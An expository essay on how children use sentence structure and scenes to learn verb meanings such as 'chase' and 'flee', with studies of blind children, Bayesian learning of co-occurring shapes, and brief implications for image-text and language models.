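People can learn to tell some verbs apart by watching events. Someone who pushes a truck usually moves it too, but sooner or later a truck will move with nobody pushing it. Chasing and fleeing hardly ever occur separately. If a fox stands its ground, it is not fleeing, but Gleitman points out that the hounds running towards it are not chasing it either.

There are a few exceptions, such as a boy who flees a stable when nothing is chasing him. Gleitman argued that children would ignore these cases because they have to ignore so many other mismatches between speech and events. Parents say "Eat your peas!" only when the child is not eating them, and in one collection of mothers' speech that she cites, 30 of the 80 sentences with "open" were not about the here and now.

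This shows that learning by observation would be slow, but not that it would fail. Irrelevant uses of a word are equally common whichever meaning is right, so a learner can still compare two meanings by counting the uses that fit only one of them. Suppose a third of all uses of "flee" have nothing to do with the scene, and one scene in a hundred shows someone running away with no pursuer. If "flee" meant "chase", about 3 uses in 1,000 would coincide with such a scene by accident. If it has its real meaning, and another 1% of its uses describe a runner without a pursuer, about 13 in 1,000 would. A thousand uses would usually be enough to tell the meanings apart, but twenty would not. Since young children learn several new words a day, they probably have a quicker method.

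### How a sentence selects one meaning

Gleitman proposed that children compare the scene with the whole sentence instead of with the verb alone. She and Barbara Landau called this *syntactic bootstrapping*. Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues (2005), in *Hard Words*, give the example of a child who watches a rabbit run after an elephant and hears "The rabbit is glorping the elephant." The child can work out the meaning in four steps:

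1. The child knows the words "rabbit" and "elephant" and can match them to the animals.
2. The scene suggests two meanings for "glorp", running after someone and running away from someone.
3. The child knows that the subject comes before the verb in English, and expects the subject to be whoever does what the verb describes.
4. The rabbit is the subject, and it is running after the elephant, so "glorp" means something like "chase".

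Swapping the two nouns reverses the conclusion:

| What the child hears | Does "chase" fit the scene? | Does "flee" fit the scene? |
|---|---|---|
| "Look, glorping!" | yes | yes |
| "The rabbit is glorping the elephant" | yes | no |
| "The elephant is glorping the rabbit" | no | yes |

The sentence alone would not be enough, because a rabbit can also lick or lift an elephant. The scene rules out licking and lifting, and the order of the nouns rules out fleeing.

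This works because *x* chases *y* exactly when *y* flees *x*. A child who remembers only that the word came up during a pursuit will have the same memories whichever meaning is right, no matter how many pursuits they see. If the child also remembers the order of the nouns, the memories will differ depending on the meaning.

The third step requires some knowledge of English. A child who believed that English puts the subject last would take every "chase" for "flee", and would never discover the mistake from sentences about pursuits. Other sentences can prevent it, such as "The boy hit the ball", heard while a boy hits a ball. This shows that the doer comes first, as long as the child expects the subject to be the doer. Without that expectation, the child could think "hit" means "get struck by".

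Gleitman and colleagues argue that children bring some of these expectations with them. Their evidence includes deaf children whose parents do not sign. These children invent their own gestures and order them consistently to show who does what, although they have no language to copy.

### Experiments with invented verbs

Fisher, Hall and colleagues (1994), in *When it is better to receive than to give*, tested whether children interpret new verbs in this way. They showed six short puppet films to 24 three-year-olds, 30 four-year-olds and 18 adults. Either of two verbs could describe each film, such as "chase" and "flee", "give" and "take", or "feed" and "eat". The children were helping a puppet who spoke little English and used invented words. A third of each age group heard only a phrase such as "Look! Ziking!" The others heard one of two sentences for each film, such as "The bunny is ziking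 the skunk" or "The skunk is ziking the bunny". The researchers then asked what the word meant.

For five of the films, one of the two verbs had the more active participant as its subject, as "chase" and "give" do. In each cell of this table, the first number is the share of answers that matched this verb, and the second is the share that matched the other:

| Age | No sentence | Sentence for "chase", "give" and so on | Sentence for "flee", "take" and so on |
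|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 53%, 18% | 70%, 13% | 20%, 50% |
| Four | 66%, 4% | 78%, 6% | 26%, 48% |
| Adults | 47%, 3% | 100%, 0% | 3%, 97% |

Without a sentence to guide them, people strongly preferred the more active participant. This preference settled an open question, as a preference for colour did for image networks. But a sentence that favoured the less active participant reversed the preference at every age.

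The effect was weaker in children than in adults. Of the 18 children who watched the film of a skunk running after a rabbit without hearing a sentence, 12 described chasing and none described fleeing. Of the 18 who heard "The bunny is ziking the skunk" with the film, only seven described fleeing and two described chasing. The other nine gave no answer, or one that did not clearly favour either verb.

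The children may have filled the gap in the sentence with a verb they already knew. Fisher and colleagues looked separately at descriptive answers, such as "licking it off the spoon" instead of "eating", and found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the children treated the invented words as synonyms for known verbs. But the children already knew a good deal of English, and because they answered immediately, the study does not show whether they would have remembered the new verbs.

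Gleitman and colleagues describe a study of two-year-olds by Letitia Naigles that suggests the ability begins earlier. The children watched a film of a duck pushing a rabbit into a squat while both animals wheeled their arms. Some heard "The duck is gorping the rabbit", and others heard "The duck and the rabbit are gorping". Two new films then showed the pushing and the arm-wheeling separately. When a voice told the children to find gorping, those who had heard the first sentence looked longer at the pushing and those who had heard the second looked longer at the arm-wheeling, though the original film had given them no reason to choose between the two.

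### The speaker's gaze

A speaker's gaze, as well as the sentence, can be a clue to what they mean. Ibbotson, Lieven and Tomasello (2013) note in *The attention-grammar interface* that adults look at the subject of their sentence more than at any other character. A child who saw a speaker watching the elephant might therefore guess that the new verb was about fleeing.

*Use of Speaker's Gaze and Syntax in Verb Learning* (Nappa, Wessel and colleagues, 2009) compares a speaker's gaze with word order as clues to a new verb's meaning. Children aged three, four and five watched videos of a man describing drawings, such as one of a rabbit chasing an elephant. He looked at one of the animals and then said either "He's mooping him", in which "he" could be either animal, or a sentence that named them, such as "The elephant's mooping the rabbit".

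Children of all ages followed the speaker's gaze. When he said "He's mooping him", his gaze influenced what they took the verb to mean. When he named the animals, it had very little effect on the youngest children and none on the older ones. So the children noticed the gaze and could use it, but they relied on word order when they had both. This is sensible, because people look at things for many reasons, while the order of nouns in an English sentence follows a rule.

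### A blind child's "look" and "see"

Landau and Gleitman came to these questions by studying how blind children learn words about vision. Gleitman recounts that when they told one blind child to touch a table but not look at it, she tapped or banged it. When they said she could now look at it, she explored all its surfaces with her hands. When told "Look up!", a sighted three-year-old in a blindfold turns her face upwards, but a blind child of the same age holds her head still and reaches into the space above.

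For this child, looking meant exploring by touch, so she could touch something without looking at it, just as something can be an animal without being a dog. She also understood that looking is something a person does and that seeing is the result, although the two usually go together.

Landau and Gleitman first thought that the child had learned to connect "look" with her hands because her mother used the word when something was within reach. To check this, they analysed recordings of the mother's speech from before the child used any verbs. An object was within reach for 72% of the mother's uses of "look" and only 39% of her uses of "see", compared with over 95% for "put", "give" and "hold". If nearness were all that mattered, "put" would have been more likely than "look" to mean exploring by hand.

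Many of the mismatches came from sentences such as "You look like a kangaroo" and "Let's see if Granny's home", which use the verbs in other senses and have a different structure from "Look at this boot". When Landau and Gleitman counted only the simplest sentence patterns, the share with an object in reach rose to 100% for "look" and 72% for "see". A child who paid attention to sentence structure could therefore have set aside most of the misleading examples before knowing what the verbs meant.

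The recordings show that this information was available, but they don't show that the child used it. They come from one mother, and the figure of 72% for "see" is based on only seven sentences. Gleitman also admits that dividing the sentences in this way took "a little fudging".

### Pinker's objections

Pinker (1994), in *How could a child use verb syntax to learn verb semantics?*, was not convinced by Gleitman's arguments that observation fails. According to Fisher and colleagues, he objected that her position assumes the child notices only sensory properties. A child who can also guess people's purposes has much more information. Fisher and colleagues reply that a richer understanding makes the problem worse, because it suggests more meanings for every scene. Both points have some force. Guessing purposes can rule out many odd interpretations, but a child who understands why the skunk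 is running after the rabbit still does not know whether "zik" describes what the skunk is doing or what the rabbit is doing.

Another objection is that sentence structure carries too little information. A language has only a few dozen basic sentence patterns but thousands of verbs. "Freeze" and "burn", for example, occur in the same patterns, so a child could not learn from those patterns alone which verb involves ice.

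Gleitman and colleagues accept that sentence structure cannot reveal a verb's whole meaning. They reply that structure works together with the scene, and that the full set of patterns a verb appears in is more informative than any single one. For example, we can explain something to someone, just as we can give a book to someone, and we can explain that it will rain, just as we can think that it will rain. Sharing patterns with both "give" and "think" suggests that "explain" describes passing on a thought.

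They support this with experiments in which adults had to guess common verbs that mothers had used when speaking to young children. Some adults saw six silent video clips for each verb, with a beep whenever the mother said it. Others saw her sentences with nonsense words replacing the verb and the other content words, as in "Why don't ver GORP telfa?"

| Information | Share of verbs guessed correctly |
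|---|---|
| Silent clips | About 15% |
| Clips and a list of the nouns in each sentence | About 30% |
| Clips and sentence patterns | Over 50% |
| Clips, nouns and sentence patterns | Nearly 80% |

The most useful clue depended on the verb. Almost everyone guessed "know" from the patterns and nobody did from the clips, while the reverse was true for "go".

Pinker concluded that sentence patterns may help children learn a verb's perspective, which distinguishes "chase" from "flee". He found no evidence that children are unable in principle to learn the rest of a verb's meaning by observation. The experiments with invented verbs fit this conclusion, because most tested perspective or whether one participant acts on another. Gleitman's claim that observation must fail is too strong even for "chase" and "flee", given the rare exceptions. Her claim that children use sentences to tell such verbs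 apart has good support.

### Shapes that always appear together

Children learning "chase" and "flee" can already see that a pursuit involves two participants. Experiments on visual learning address the more basic question of what people store when some parts of a scene always occur together and there are no words to learn.

In experiments that József Fiser and Richard Aslin published in 2005, adults watched scenes made of unfamiliar shapes, some of which always appeared in fixed groups. They remembered a pair of shapes less well if it was part of a larger group than if it formed a group of its own. Learning the whole group apparently made its parts less memorable, even though every part had been visible.

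Gergő Orbán, Fiser and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2008. They compared people with a Bayesian learner, which weighs each possible explanation by how probable it makes the data. Their learner looks for the smallest set of groups that accounts for the scenes. People recognised groups even when pair frequencies gave no useful information, which this theory predicts but a theory based on links between pairs does not.

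A small calculation shows why a Bayesian learner prefers groups. Suppose a star and a cross appear together in five of ten scenes and are both absent from the other five. One explanation is that there is a single unit, which appears with some unknown probability. Another is that there are two shapes, and that each of the four possible scenes (both, neither, only the star, only the cross) has its own unknown probability. If the learner starts with no preference between the explanations or between the possible values of these probabilities, the ten scenes make the single unit 26 times as probable as the two shapes. After *N* scenes of this kind, the factor is

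(*N* + 2)(*N* + 3)/6,

which is about 1,750 after 100 scenes.

The explanation with two shapes is consistent with every scene, but the learner favors the one with a single unit. The two-shape explanation also allows a star without a cross, so it gives less probability to the scenes that did occur. A single unit describes the observed scenes efficiently, because one yes-or-no answer per scene records everything that two would, in half the space.

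Treating the cross and star as a single unit becomes an error if the learner concludes that a star can't appear on its own. A learner that represents them as two shapes would give a lone star a probability of 1 in 14 after the ten scenes. A learner that keeps both explanations in mind can change its view as soon as a lone star appears, though it might need to see several if it sometimes overlooks shapes. A learner that has discarded the parts has no other explanation to switch to. It would also struggle with a word that meant only "star", or with a question about what would remain if someone covered the cross.

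These experiments are easier than the cases that interested William James. The shapes had visible edges and gaps between them, so anyone who looked closely could see that a pair contained two things. Someone who had only ever felt cold, wet objects would find no such gap between the coldness and the wetness.

### From people to machines

Captions can give image-text models the kind of information that word order gives children, because "a rabbit chasing an elephant" and "an elephant chasing a rabbit" contain the same words in a different order. But a model trained on this information may not use it, much as CLIP often fails at binding.

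The guessing experiments suggest that written sentences can sometimes separate meanings that scenes cannot, which is encouraging for models that learn from text. But the adults who guessed "know" from sentence patterns already knew English grammar and what knowing is, so they only had to match a familiar idea to a missing word. A language model has to learn both the patterns and whatever it represents about knowing from the same text. The visual experiments help explain why a sparse autoencoder might use one unit for two features that always occur together, but they don't show whether the language model it was trained on has also combined those features.

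Studies of children cannot show which assumptions a particular network makes either. Gleitman and colleagues describe a test by Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues with speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India. To turn "The horse rises" into "The alligator raises the horse", Kannada speakers add a noun and a verb suffix. Because they often leave nouns out, the suffix is the more reliable sign that someone is causing the action. Young children nevertheless relied on the number of nouns and ignored the suffix, while adults used both. This suggests that the children had an expectation they had not learned from the statistics of Kannada. A network that learned to follow the most reliable cue would use the suffix, so the same sentences could test whether a model trained on Kannada relies on the number of nouns, as the children did.
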